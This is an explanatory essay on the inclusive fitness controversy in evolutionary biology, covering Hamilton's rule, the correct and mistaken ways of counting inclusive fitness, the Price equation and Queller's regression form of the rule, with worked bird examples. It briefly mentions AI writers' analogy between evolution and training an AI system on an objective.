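# The inclusive fitness controversy and what organisms are designed to maximize

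## What it means to say organisms are designed to maximize something

Inclusive fitness is a measure of an organism's reproductive success that counts its effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own. The English biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced the idea in 1964, and biologists still disagree about whether natural selection produces organisms that act as if they were maximizing it. The disagreement matters outside biology because some writers on artificial intelligence say that evolution "trained" humans on "inclusive genetic fitness", much as engineers train an AI system on a measurable objective, and that humans do not pursue it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, argued in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that evolution's focus on inclusive genetic fitness "was not faithfully transmitted" to people. His colleague Nate Soares drew the same conclusion in a post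 titled *humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022).

### Alleles and organisms

An allele is a version of a gene. A bird inherits one copy of most of its genes from each parent, so it may carry two copies of the same allele or two different alleles. The frequency of an allele is its share of all the copies of that gene in a population. Frequencies change from generation to generation for several reasons, including chance and mutation. Natural selection is the part of the change that occurs because the bearers of some alleles leave more offspring than the bearers of others.

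An individual's personal fitness is the expected number of its own surviving offspring. Because this is an expected number, it doesn't depend on luck. If lightning kills one of two identical twins young, both still had the same personal fitness.

Usually an allele spreads because the organisms that carry it do well. A hare with an allele for slightly longer legs escapes a few more foxes, leaves a few more leverets, and the allele becomes commoner. But an allele can spread while organisms do worse, and a small invented example shows how. Suppose that birds meet in pairs and that a bird left to itself raises two offspring. A helper gives up one of its own offspring and by doing so adds two to its partner's brood. Each bird then raises the following number:

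| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Bird helps** | 3 | 1 |
| **Bird does not help** | 4 | 2 |

If birds pair at random, helpers and non-helpers meet helpful partners equally often, so non-helpers always average one more offspring. The allele for not helping spreads until nobody helps. Birds that raised three offspring each when nearly everyone helped now raise two. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, uses a case of this sort to correct the old mistaken belief that selection works for the good of the species. Selfishness spreads because selfish individuals have more offspring than their selfless neighbours, and the average falls because everyone's neighbours become more selfish.

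If the payoffs in the table stay the same but helpers always pair with helpers, helpers raise three offspring each while non-helpers raise two, and the helping allele spreads. Helping still reduces the helper's own brood, since any single helper that stopped would raise four. The allele spreads because its carriers now have helpful partners. Gardner explains this more generally as a difference between correlation and cause. When relatives do not interact, an allele correlated with high fitness normally causes it. When they do, a bird may have a large brood because a relative carries the same allele, even though its own copy makes its brood smaller.

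### The sterile worker

Biologists call a behaviour altruistic when it lowers the actor's personal fitness and raises another organism's, whatever the motive. The worker honeybee is the standard extreme case. She cleans the comb, feeds larvae that are not hers, forages, may die stinging an intruder, and usually leaves no offspring. If selection preserves traits that help their bearers reproduce, it is hard to see how it could preserve a pattern of development that usually prevents reproduction.

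Charles Darwin saw sterile worker insects as a serious difficulty for his theory, one "appearing insuperable". His answer in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) was that selection can act on the family as well as the individual. He compared this to cattle breeding. A breeder who wants well-marbled beef finds out which animal has it only after slaughter, but he can then breed from that animal's relatives. Darwin had no theory of genes, but in modern terms, the queen and the workers carry the same sorts of alleles, and a female larva's diet largely determines which she becomes. An allele that makes underfed larvae into diligent workers is therefore also carried by the queen, who passes it on though it has no such effect in her. If the workers' labour lets her produce enough extra young, the allele can spread even though the workers never breed.

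This shows only that sterility is possible. It doesn't show how closely related helpers must be to those they help, or whether relatedness got such colonies started.

Colony life of this kind is called eusociality. A species is eusocial when parents and grown offspring live together, colony members cooperate in raising the young, and some members reproduce little or not at all. Ants, termites, honeybees and some wasps are eusocial, and so is the shrimp *Synalpheus regalis*, whose large defenders protect the colony's juveniles. The division of labour can be very lopsided. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, mention higher termites whose mature colonies can contain more than a million workers.

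Ants, bees and wasps also share an unusual way of determining sex, called haplodiploidy. Unfertilized eggs develop into males, which have one set of chromosomes, and fertilized eggs develop into females, which have two. A father has only one set to give, so all his daughters receive the same genes from him. Full sisters therefore share the half of their genes that came from their father and, on average, half of the half that came from their mother. Their relatedness is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, higher than a mother's relatedness of 1/2 to her own daughter, though a female's relatedness to her brother is only 1/4. These figures made haplodiploidy look like a promising explanation for why so many ants, bees and wasps have sterile workers. It cannot be a requirement, since termites also have sterile workers and both sexes of termite have two sets of chromosomes.

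### Three questions about one bird

A bird that feeds its sister's chicks is an easier example than a sterile worker bee, because nobody has much idea what a bee's life is like from the inside. In some cooperatively breeding species, as Wild and West describe, helpers delay their own reproduction and care for the young of others, often family members. People who argue about evolution and purpose often confuse three questions about such a bird.

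Suppose a rare allele makes a bird help feed her sister's chicks, and as a result she raises one fewer chick of her own while her sister raises three more. Each of the helper's own chicks would have had a one in two chance of inheriting the allele from her, and each niece or nephew has a one in four chance of carrying it. On average, the allele loses half a copy and gains three quarters of one, so it spreads. It would break even if the sister raised two extra chicks and decline if she raised only one. Hamilton's rule generalizes this calculation, which tracks one gene in a population and requires no view of the bird as a whole.

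Whether there is a quantity the bird acts as if to maximize is a question about everything an individual does, including how many trips it makes to the nest, how long it stays before leaving to breed, and what it does when a hawk appears. If there is such a quantity, a biologist who knew it could predict all of these from one principle. The bird's feeding of chicks that are not its own counts against the most obvious candidate, the number of its own chicks. Some sum over the chicks of the whole family might do better. But the spread of one allele for one behaviour is not enough to show that the bird acts as if to maximize any single quantity in everything it does.

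What the bird wants depends on her nervous system. Perhaps she wants to fill a gaping, noisy mouth near the place where she hatched. Such a simple rule would work as long as the mouths near home usually belonged to relatives, and she would need no concept of a niece. Reed warblers feed the cuckoo chick that has taken over their nest, which suggests that a cuckoo can provide whatever stimulus prompts them to feed. One could identify that stimulus by swapping chicks between nests or playing recorded begging calls, but not by counting descendants.

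Most of the inclusive fitness controversy concerns how alleles spread and whether any quantity is maximized. It has little to do with what organisms want, although the AI writers' claim that humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness is partly about wants. In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017) explains that both camps accept that kin selection happens, meaning that interactions between genetic relatives affect the direction of selection. They disagree about how much it explains in particular cases such as eusociality, but he thinks the main dispute is over the value of two tools Hamilton made. Hamilton's rule is a statement about populations, while inclusive fitness, as Hamilton conceived it, is a property of an individual organism. One can accept the rule and doubt that individuals maximize anything.

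### Acting as if

A maximand is a quantity that selection drives individuals to act as if they were maximizing. To say that a bird has a maximand is to say that one could predict its behaviour by imagining that it chose, among the things it could do, whichever made that quantity largest. The bird need not have this goal. Similarly, one can calculate the path of a light ray passing from air into water by assuming that it takes the quickest route between two points, although light has no goal of arriving quickly.

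Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, test this idea using what the philosopher Elliott Sober called the "heuristic of personification": selection favours a trait if and only if a rational individual trying to maximize its fitness would choose that trait over the alternatives. They first work out which of two types of organism takes over when the organisms interact in pairs and reproduce. Then they treat the same interaction as a game between two rational players, give both players a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and find the game's Nash equilibria, the pairs of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone. If the equilibrium matches the type that took over, organisms evolve to behave as if maximizing that utility.

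Personal fitness fails the test, as the table of paired birds shows. A rational player that cares only about its own number of offspring never helps, because not helping gains it one more offspring whatever its partner does. When birds pair at random, selection also favors not helping. But when helpers pair with helpers, selection produces a population of helpers, even though such a player would still choose not to help. Okasha and Martens draw this conclusion from a model with the same structure, and it is the reason for looking beyond personal fitness.

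Passing the test would not mean that animals are perfect. Gardner cites William Paley, the theologian who compared organisms to watches and remarked that even a broken watch is plainly made for a purpose. Gardner accepts that mutation and chance keep organisms short of the optimum, and calls the view that they are entirely optimal a caricature that observation immediately refutes. Biologists still assume optimality when they do research. They calculate what the best possible animal would do and compare it with the real one, and a large mismatch usually leads them to look for some fact about the animal's life that they left out. This is a reasonable way to do research, but it means that an animal's poor performance never counts as evidence against a maximand. Birch is more doubtful than Gardner that real populations come close to the optimum. He thinks how close they come depends on such things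 as the stability of the environment and the genetics of the trait, and has to be checked case by case.

For traits that affect only their bearer, the case for a maximand rests on a theorem that R. A. Fisher published in 1930. Fisher showed that the increase in a population's average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. A variance is never negative, so selection by itself never lowers average fitness. Average fitness can still fall overall, as it did among the randomly paired birds, because their partners became worse and this outweighed the effect of selection. According to Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Hamilton did something similar for social traits. They add that a quantity belonging to the individual is useful in practice because people who study behaviour mostly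 predict and measure whole animals.

### Two conditions on a maximand

Wild and West set out two conditions for a quantity to be a maximand. The individual must have full control of it, because an organism cannot maximize what it does not control, and selection must favour genes that increase it.

A quantity can satisfy either condition without the other. A bird controls how many feeding trips it makes in a day, but selection does not favour ever more trips regardless of which nest it feeds or the cost to itself. Selection does favour alleles whose bearers have, on average, more surviving offspring, but a mother's brood may be large because her sister is feeding it. The mother's personal fitness therefore depends on her sister's behaviour, which she does not control, as well as on her own.

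The requirement of full control needs some qualification, because otherwise nothing would meet it. Every bird's success depends on the weather and on how many rivals want the same nest holes. Wild and West count such influences as long as they are averages over the whole population, which affect everybody alike and would not noticeably change if one bird behaved differently. They remove effects peculiar to one individual's surroundings, such as having an unusually helpful sister. One of the current disputes over inclusive fitness depends on this distinction.

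Hamilton's measure is meant to meet both conditions. It excludes the part of an individual's reproductive success that is due to its neighbours' social behaviour, and adds the individual's effects on its neighbours' reproductive success, weighted by relatedness. *Adaptation and Inclusive Fitness* (West and Gardner, 2013) defends it as the quantity that organisms should appear designed to maximize. Lehmann and Rousset (2019) also require that the individual control the quantity, but conclude that inclusive fitness does not generally meet this requirement. In the populations they model, inclusive fitness depends on which kinds of individuals live alongside which others, and events in earlier generations usually determine that before the individual is born.

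## 1963 to 1982: Hamilton's rule and how inclusive fitness is counted

Hamilton worked out his rule as a PhD student at the London School of Economics. *Hamilton's Rule* (Gardner, 2015) describes the work as a reaction against explaining social behaviour by the good of the species, a habit Hamilton had met as an undergraduate at Cambridge. He first wrote a long paper, which a reviewer, later revealed to be the biologist John Maynard Smith, asked him to split in two. While it was in review, Hamilton sent a short summary to *Nature*, which immediately rejected it and suggested he try a psychology or sociology journal. *The American Naturalist* published the summary as a letter in 1963. The letter, just over two pages long, explains how an allele for altruism can spread but does not use the term "inclusive fitness". The biologist E. L. Charnov introduced the name "Hamilton's rule" in 1977.

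Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, began with an earlier attempt by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane to explain altruism. Haldane had supposed that a population lives in small tribes and that a tribe grows faster the more altruists it contains. Altruists can then become more numerous for a while. But within every tribe they leave fewer offspring than their selfish neighbours, so their share keeps falling, and eventually their number falls too. Hamilton saw only one way for altruism to last, which was for something to keep sorting the altruists back together so that they were concentrated in some of the tribes. Families do this in every generation, because an animal that inherits an allele usually has relatives that inherited it as well.

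### Following one allele

In the earlier example, a bird raises one fewer chick so that her sister can raise three more. Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number her sister gains, and G, in Hamilton's notation, is the rare allele that makes her help.

Each of the helper's own offspring has a one in two chance of carrying G. Each niece or nephew has a one in four chance, because the sister has a one in two chance of having inherited G and, if she did, passes it to half of her offspring. On average, G loses c/2 copies and gains b/4, so it spreads when b/4 > c/2, or ½b > c.

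The condition becomes ¼b > c for half-siblings, who share one parent, and ⅛b > c for first cousins. The general form is rb > c, where r is relatedness. Hamilton remarked that an animal acting on this principle would give up its life to save more than two brothers, "but not for less".

This derivation assumes that G is rare, so a niece is unlikely to get it from anyone but her mother. Hamilton's reasoning also covers common alleles. He asked whether the behaviour adds to the gene pool (all the copies of the gene in the population) a small set of genes in which G is more concentrated than it already is in the pool.

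If G makes up 20% of the pool and the helper has two copies, her own concentration is 100%. On average, half of her sister's alleles come from the same parental gene copies as her own. The other half are effectively random draws from the pool, so on average 20% of them are G. The sister's expected concentration is therefore ½ × 100% + ½ × 20% = 60%, compared with 20% for an unrelated bird.

Extra offspring raise G's share of the pool only if the parent's concentration of G is above the average. If birds mate at random, the other parent's genes are average on the whole, so they don't affect the direction of change. The helper's concentration is 80 points above average and her sister's is 40 points above. Losing c of the helper's offspring lowers G's share in proportion to 80c, and the sister's b extra offspring raise it in proportion to 40b. G spreads when 40b > 80c, which simplifies to ½b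 > c, as before.

Relatedness, properly defined, is the ratio of those two differences:

r = (recipient's concentration of the allele − population average) ÷ (actor's concentration − population average)

The ratio for full sisters stays the same whether the allele is rare or nearly universal:

| G's share of the pool | Helper with two copies | Her sister, on average | Sister's excess ÷ helper's excess |
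|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50.5% | 49.5 ÷ 99 = ½ |
| 20% | 100% | 60% | 40 ÷ 80 = ½ |
| 99% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.5 ÷ 1 = ½ |

Statisticians call this kind of ratio a regression coefficient. It gives the average departure from the norm in one individual for each unit of departure in another. Hamilton noted that when selection is slow, this coefficient is very close to the "coefficient of relationship" that the geneticist Sewall Wright had defined from family trees. That is why one can usually calculate r from a pedigree.

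### Sharing 99% of genes with everyone

In 1978 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn called this calculation misleading because a parent and child share far more than half of their genes, and so do any two strangers. By the estimates he used, people whom sociobiologists treat as unrelated share more than 99% of their genes. If so, it is hard to see why selection should favour kindness to a sister over kindness to everybody.

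Dawkins (1979), in *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection*, granted that two random members of a species share the great majority of their genes but denied that anything follows about altruism. Washburn's figure includes all the places in the genome where everybody has the same version, and selection cannot change the frequency of those versions. Relatedness concerns the places where individuals differ, and there a stranger carries each version, on average, at the population frequency. If a bird helps a stranger raise extra chicks, those chicks carry G on average in the same proportion as the gene pool, even when that proportion is 99%. The extra chicks therefore leave G's frequency unchanged, while the helper's loss of its own chicks lowers it. A stranger's r is zero, however much of the genome the two birds share.

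Dawkins made the argument without algebra. He imagined a population of universal altruists, who help any member of the species, and added a few kin altruists, who help only close relatives. Kin altruism spreads because kin altruists' help goes disproportionately to other kin altruists, while universal altruists also help kin altruists. If kin altruists are already the majority, a few universal altruists cannot invade, because they help carriers of the rival allele as readily as carriers of their own.

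Dawkins called it lazy to answer Washburn by saying that r is only about rare genes, since the rule holds at every gene frequency. He also thought it insufficient to say, as Hamilton had, that siblings share half of their genes "identical by descent", meaning copied from the same gene in a recent common ancestor. Selection would in principle favour an allele that helped copies of itself whatever their origin. His example is an allele that gives its bearers a green beard and also makes them kind to anyone else with a green beard. Such an allele could spread among unrelated individuals. Dawkins thought this improbable, and he agreed with Maynard Smith that kinship is the most plausible reason for altruists to meet one another more often than they would by chance.

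Animals that reproduce without sex show why the comparison with the average matters. Some races of lizards consist entirely of the identical descendants of one female. Helping a neighbour in such a race favours no allele over another, because the neighbour is no more similar to the helper than any other lizard in the race is. Hamilton's rule therefore gives no reason to expect altruism among them, even though r calculated from a pedigree is 1 for any two of them. The nine-banded armadillo, however, reproduces sexually and bears identical quadruplets. Because the four match one another and differ from other litters, Dawkins did expect altruism among them, though he knew of no good evidence either way.

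The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins objected that animals could hardly work out r, since many peoples have no words for fractions. Dawkins replied that a snail grows its shell in a logarithmic spiral without calculating logarithms.

### Strip, then add

The rule so far is about an allele. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) wanted a measure of the success of the animal carrying the allele, one that would play the same role for social behaviour as personal fitness did in the older theory. He gave every individual the same basic unit of reproduction, then added the effects of its own genes and of its neighbours on its reproduction. He called the total, which is personal fitness broken down by cause, "neighbour modulated" fitness.

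Inclusive fitness assigns the offspring to different individuals. One begins with neighbour-modulated fitness and strips out everything due to the individual's social environment, harms as well as benefits. What remains is the number of offspring it would have had if its neighbours had not affected it, after paying for its own behaviour. One then adds the harms and benefits that the individual causes to its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by relatedness. In symbols close to Hamilton's:

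Neighbour-modulated fitness = basic unit + effect on itself + neighbours' effects on it

Inclusive fitness = basic unit + effect on itself + sum of (r × its effect on each neighbour)

To compare the two, suppose birds live in pairs of full sisters and a bird left to itself raises two offspring. A rare allele makes its carriers help their sisters. Each carrier then raises one fewer offspring, and her sister raises three more.

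| Bird | Offspring it raises | Inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Helper whose sister helps | 2 − 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 − 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5 |
| Helper whose sister does not help | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5 |
| Non-helper whose sister helps | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Non-helper whose sister does not help | 2 | 2 |

Half of the helpers have a sister who also helps, so helpers raise (4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.5 offspring on average. Because the allele is rare, almost every non-helper has a sister who doesn't help, so non-helpers average 2 and the helping allele spreads. The inclusive fitness column gives the same two figures and therefore the same prediction. In the count of offspring raised, a helper's average includes the 1.5 offspring she can expect to gain from her sister's help. Her inclusive fitness instead includes the help she gives, multiplied by one half, which is also 1.5. The two amounts are equal because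 a helper is as likely to share the allele with the sister she helps as with the sister who might help her.

The columns differ for individual birds. A helper's brood may be one or four, depending on whether her sister also helps, but her inclusive fitness is 2.5 in either case because it counts only the effects of her own behaviour. Hamilton also had a practical reason for counting this way. The formula for neighbour-modulated fitness required the likely genotypes of all an individual's neighbours, which made it "rather unwieldy". When he credited each effect to the individual that caused it, he needed only r.

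Hamilton also worked out how fast alleles for helping relatives spread. When a helper enables its sister to have more offspring, on average only half the genes in those extra offspring are additional copies of the helper's. The rest are a sample of the existing gene pool, so they add to the total number of genes without changing allele frequencies. Hamilton called this the "diluting effect". It slows selection but cannot reverse its direction. An allele that benefits its carriers' siblings spreads at exactly half the speed of one that gives the same benefit to the carriers themselves.

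The same arithmetic limits selfishness. A bird that takes food from its sister gains some offspring and causes her to lose others, which count half as much. In Hamilton's model, siblings should rob one another as long as the thief can use at least half of what it takes. For half-siblings a quarter is enough, and losses to unrelated victims do not count.

### What Hamilton proved about maximization

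In the paper's abstract, Hamilton wrote that species following his model should evolve so that each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". He proved a narrower result, that when individuals benefit their neighbours, selection raises the population's average inclusive fitness until it reaches a local maximum, where small changes in allele frequencies cannot improve it. When individuals harm their neighbours, he could show only that each generation changes roughly in the direction of higher average inclusive fitness, and that the change might overshoot and leave the average lower than before.

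Average inclusive fitness can rise while birds raise fewer offspring. Suppose that helping costs one offspring and gives the sister 1.5, and that 40% of birds help. Each act of helping adds half an offspring to the population, so the average brood is 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.2. A helper's inclusive fitness is 2 − 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, so the average inclusive fitness is 0.4 × 1.75 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.9. Helping fails Hamilton's rule, since 0.75 is less than 1, and the allele declines until nobody helps. By then, average inclusive fitness has risen from 1.9 to 2, while the average brood has shrunk from 2.2 to 2.

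The proof needs several assumptions, many of which Hamilton listed in a section on the "artificialities" of the model. It assumes that each organism breeds once, at the end of a fixed period, and it follows a single gene in a population that mates at random. Relatedness calculated from a pedigree is accurate only if selection is slow, and it doesn't apply to a new mutation, which a sibling may lack. Hamilton later used an equation by George Price to derive the rule under more general assumptions.

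Hamilton's model assumes that effects on fitness add up, and this assumption has caused the most trouble since. It means that a benefit is the same size whatever the recipient's genotype and however well the recipient is already doing. Hamilton thought this reasonable for gifts but much less so for theft and fighting, where the outcome depends on both parties. Without additivity, the stripping step has no clear meaning. Suppose that two sisters who both help can drive off a hawk that neither could face alone, and that each raises two more chicks as a result. Those chicks are due to the combination of the sisters' behaviours, an effect biologists call synergy. Stripping the chicks from both sisters leaves them uncounted, while crediting all four to each sister counts them twice.

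Birch explains that the definition makes sense only if an organism's reproductive success is a sum of parts, each caused by one individual and each depending only on that individual's genes. In his example, a bird that gives an alarm call reveals its own position to the predator, so it benefits less from the calls of others. The value of a neighbour's call then depends on the recipient's genes as well as the caller's. Birch thinks these assumptions are unlikely to be exactly true of any real population.

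Hamilton's algebra also describes the average inclusive fitness of genotypes, not that of individual animals. He acknowledged this but called the inclusive fitness of an individual "nevertheless a useful" idea, because it lets one ask whether a trait is in the individual's interest. In the 1963 letter he had said, without giving details, that the rule would still hold for traits influenced by many genes, including genes that interact. Gardner, who defends the theory, says there is still intense debate about whether and how such complications fit into it.

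### Counting the same chick twice

Many readers learned about inclusive fitness from textbooks, which often left out Hamilton's step of stripping out the offspring an individual raised thanks to help from others. The most influential was *Sociobiology* (1975) by the Harvard entomologist E. O. Wilson. Its glossary defined inclusive fitness as an individual's own fitness plus its influence on the fitness of relatives other than direct descendants. This definition counts offspring raised thanks to a relative's help twice, once in the parent's own fitness and again in the helper's influence on its relatives. Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, corrected the mistake in a two-page article in *Nature* called *How not to measure inclusive fitness* (1982).

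The mistake can reverse a prediction. Suppose again that there are pairs of sisters, with a rare helping allele, a cost of one offspring and a benefit of 1.5. A helper starts with two offspring, gives up one, and has an even chance of receiving 1.5 from her sister, so on average she raises 2 − 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. Non-helpers raise 2, so the allele must decline.

Wilson's definition adds half of the 1.5 offspring a helper gives her sister to the helper's own 1.75, for a total of 2.5. A non-helper has 2, so helping appears to bring a gain of 0.5, and altruism would be expected to spread. This gain equals b − c because the total includes both the help received (½b) and the help given (½b). Hamilton's definition removes the 0.75 the helper gained from help received before adding the 0.75 for the help she gives. The result is 1.75, so the effect of helping is ½b − c = 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, which correctly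 predicts that altruism declines.

For any relationship, the faulty count gives 2rb − c where the correct one gives rb − c, so it makes altruism look worthwhile at half the benefit that Hamilton's rule requires. A gift to a cousin, for example, would need to be worth only four times its cost instead of eight. Some biologists have since deliberately proposed a count like Wilson's, under the name folk inclusive fitness.

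Another version of the error counts all the offspring of an individual's relatives, including those the individual did nothing to help produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* defines inclusive fitness as an individual's own reproductive output plus her kin's output weighted by relatedness, and describes this as a simplification. With the same pairs of sisters, the helper's total is her own 1.75 plus half of her sister's average of 3, or 3.25. The non-helper's total is 2 plus half of 2, or 3. Helping again looks advantageous, this time by 0.25.

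Wild and West describe a version of the error that occurs over a lifetime. In some species a young bird helps at a relative's nest and later breeds with the assistance of younger helpers. The extra chicks that result from this later help belong in the younger helpers' inclusive fitness, because the younger helpers caused them. Also counting those chicks as a benefit of the older bird's earlier helping exaggerates the advantage of helping.

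A dispute about divorce in birds involved the same error. Shana Caro and colleagues compared 60 bird species and found that chicks' begging reflected their needs less accurately where parents were more likely to die or separate. They argued that chicks in such species have less reason to leave food for their parents' later broods, which will contain only half-siblings. Two critics answered that divorced parents raise two later broods between them. A chick would then have twice as many future siblings, each half as closely related, and the two effects would cancel.

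Levin, Caro and colleagues (2019), in *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness*, replied that only the siblings who exist because of the chick's restraint should count. Suppose a chick that begs for less saves each parent enough food to raise one extra offspring later. If the parents stay together, the chick gains two extra full siblings, worth 2 × ½ = 1. If they separate, it gains one extra half-sibling in each new family, worth 2 × ¼ = ½. The other chicks in those families don't count because they would have hatched anyway.

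Levin and colleagues then checked the result with a simple neighbour-modulated model, which tracked a chick's own success. In this model, selection favours a chick taking two-thirds of its parents' resources when parents never separate, and eight-ninths when they always do. They allow that divorce might not matter if the supply of eggs and sperm, rather than food for the young, limited how many offspring parents could have, but they think this is unlikely in birds. They recommend the neighbour-modulated method as a safeguard when verbal arguments get complicated, because it counts each offspring only as its own parents' success.

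## 1970 to 2009: The regression form of Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's 1964 derivation of rb > c assumed that the effects of behaviour on fitness add together. Between 1970 and 1992, Hamilton and then the biologist David Queller rederived the rule by a different method, and Queller's version does not need that assumption. But b and c have a different meaning in this version. They are slopes, which a biologist finds by fitting a linear equation to the brood sizes of a whole population, and they need not equal the number of chicks that any particular bird gives up or gains.

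### The Price equation

Both derivations start from an equation in a two-page article in *Nature*, Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*. In the notation biologists now use, it reads:

average of w × change in the average of g = Cov(w, g) + average of (w × Δg)

Here w is the number of offspring an individual has, and g is its concentration of some allele G, which is 1 if it has two copies, ½ if it has one and 0 if it has none. Their covariance, Cov(w, g), measures whether individuals with more of the allele have more offspring. Δg is the fraction of an individual's offspring that received G from it, minus the individual's own g, so it measures unfairness in inheritance.

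Four birds are enough to check the equation:

| Bird | Concentration of G | Offspring | Departure from average G | Departure from average offspring | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | +½ | +1 | ½ |
| B | ½ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | ½ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −½ | −1 | ½ |

The covariance is the average of the last column, ¼. Dividing it by the average brood size of 2 gives ⅛, so the frequency of G should rise from 50% to 62.5%. Counting directly gives the same answer. If inheritance is fair, A passes G to all three of its offspring, B and C each pass it to one of their two, and D passes it to none, so five of the eight offspring receive G.

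Now suppose that B happens to pass G to both of its offspring. Its Δg is 1 − ½ = ½, which multiplied by its two offspring gives 1. Averaging over the four birds gives ¼, and dividing by 2 gives ⅛, which raises G's frequency to 75%, or six out of eight. Luck of this kind averages out in a large population, but some alleles regularly get into more than half of their bearer's eggs or sperm, and their advantage appears in the last term of the equation. Biologists who want to study selection alone usually leave this term out, as the rest of this section does.

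The equation requires no assumptions about how organisms live, because it only rearranges a count of alleles and offspring. Price noted that it holds however genes interact and whether or not mating is random, even for imaginary species with more than two sexes. It also applies outside genetics. For example, if students with higher IQs are more likely to finish a course, it gives the difference in average IQ between those who start and those who finish. Price was surprised that nobody had noticed such a simple relation. He suspected that it was missed because most theorists considered only species with two copies of each gene, where the covariance takes such a simple form that it is hard to recognize.

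Price also recommended plotting each individual as a point, with its concentration of the allele, g, on the horizontal axis and its number of offspring on the vertical axis, and drawing the best-fitting straight line. The slope of that line is the covariance of g and offspring number divided by the variance of g, so the change due to selection is proportional to the slope. He pointed out that this holds even if the line fits the points poorly. Anyone with a theory about why dolphins play or why deer shed their antlers could imagine such a plot and ask whether the slope would differ from zero.

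### Hamilton's second derivation

Price's covariance pairs each bird's brood with its own genes. This is awkward for altruism, because much of a bird's brood may be due to some other bird. In 1970 Hamilton put neighbour-modulated fitness into Price's equation, splitting each bird's brood into a basic unit and everybody's effects on it. This multiplies each effect by the recipient's departure from the average concentration of G. Hamilton replaced the recipient's departure with r times the actor's, so a chick gained by a full sister, for example, counts as half a chick gained by the helper. One can then add up the effects by the bird that caused them, and each bird's total is its inclusive fitness.

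Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, explains that Hamilton established r as a regression coefficient in his 1970 paper, having only roughly described the right measure in his first papers. Hamilton noted that the coefficient was exact only for his own models, but he expected it to be approximately right under many other assumptions.

This derivation doesn't require the birds to be relatives. By 1975 Hamilton had concluded that kinship is "just one way" of making r positive. Altruists might recognize each other, or the allele that makes them altruistic might also make them prefer a certain habitat, so they settle near one another. Altruism could spread in either case.

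### Fitting b and c

Hamilton still assumed that fitness effects were fixed amounts that add up. Queller dropped this assumption in *A general model for kin selection* (1992), and later set out the steps of the derivation in *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind* (2011).

Suppose that birds interact in pairs and that a biologist has recorded three things about every bird: its number of offspring w, its own concentration of the allele g, and its partner's concentration g′. The biologist writes

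w = a − c × g + b × g′ + e

and chooses a, b and c to make the predictions as close as possible to the real broods. The remainder e is whatever the equation gets wrong about each bird. "As close as possible" means that the squares of these errors add up to the smallest possible total, which is the standard way of fitting a line. Roughly speaking, c is how many fewer offspring a bird with the allele has than a bird without it when their partners are alike, and b is how many more offspring a bird has when its partner carries the allele.

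Putting this expression into Price's covariance gives

Cov(w, g) = −c × Cov(g, g) + b × Cov(g′, g) + Cov(e, g)

The constant a has gone because it is the same for every bird. The last term is zero because of the way the biologist chose b and c. If birds with more of the allele tended to have bigger broods than predicted, a smaller c would have fitted the records better, so the best-fitting c leaves no such tendency. Cov(g, g) is just the variance of g, and dividing everything by it leaves

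Cov(w, g) ÷ variance of g = rb − c

where r is Cov(g′, g) divided by the variance of g. This is the same relatedness as before. A variance is positive whenever individuals differ, so the left side is positive exactly when selection increases the allele. Therefore selection increases the allele exactly when rb > c.

This is the regression form of Hamilton's rule, and it always gives the correct direction of selection. The derivation makes no assumptions about why one brood is larger than another. If someone replaced every brood size in the biologist's records with a random number, the fitted b and c would change, but rb − c would still have the same sign as the covariance between the new numbers and the allele.

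Queller also shows that if the phase of the moon replaces the partner's genes in the equation, the same steps lead to an equally correct rule, with a coefficient linking a bird's genes to the moon in place of relatedness. He prefers the version with the partner because partners affect each other's broods, whereas a bird cannot affect the moon. Biologists later argued over whether a rule guaranteed to be correct in this way explains anything.

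### When the biologist can't see the genes

The guarantee depends on knowing which birds carry the allele. Field biologists usually know only how the birds behave, and in that case the error term may not drop out.

For example, suppose that birds give varying amounts of help. Each unit of help leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and its partner with six more. Partners are related by ¼, and genes account for half of the variation in helping, with chance differences between birds accounting for the rest. Selection favours more help, since ¼ × 6 = 1.5 is greater than 1. But a biologist who compares brood sizes only with the birds' own helping would find 0.25 fewer offspring for each extra unit of help. A bird that gives one more unit can expect only ⅛ of a unit more from its partner, because the relatedness of ¼ applies only to the genetic half of the variation. The expected gain is 6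 × ⅛ = 0.75 offspring, which is less than the one offspring lost by helping.

The biologist would wrongly conclude that helping must decline. Birds with helpful partners have larger broods than this equation predicts, and they are also more likely to carry alleles for helping, so Cov(e, g) is no longer zero. Adding the partner's behaviour to the equation corrects the mistake and gives c = 1 and b = 6. Queller's "separation condition" is the requirement that the errors be uncorrelated with the genes. It is the only assumption in his derivation once the transmission term is dropped, and it always holds if b and c describe effects of genes.

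### A game with synergy

Queller had written earlier about synergy, the kind of effect two sisters have when they can drive off a hawk only together. In the abstract of *Kinship, reciprocity and synergism in the evolution of social behaviour* (1985), he wrote that Hamilton's rule "fails because of synergistic effects" and offered a correction. This is compatible with the regression form, which cannot fail, because the rule he corrected has fixed numbers for b and c, set by what the behaviour does to each party.

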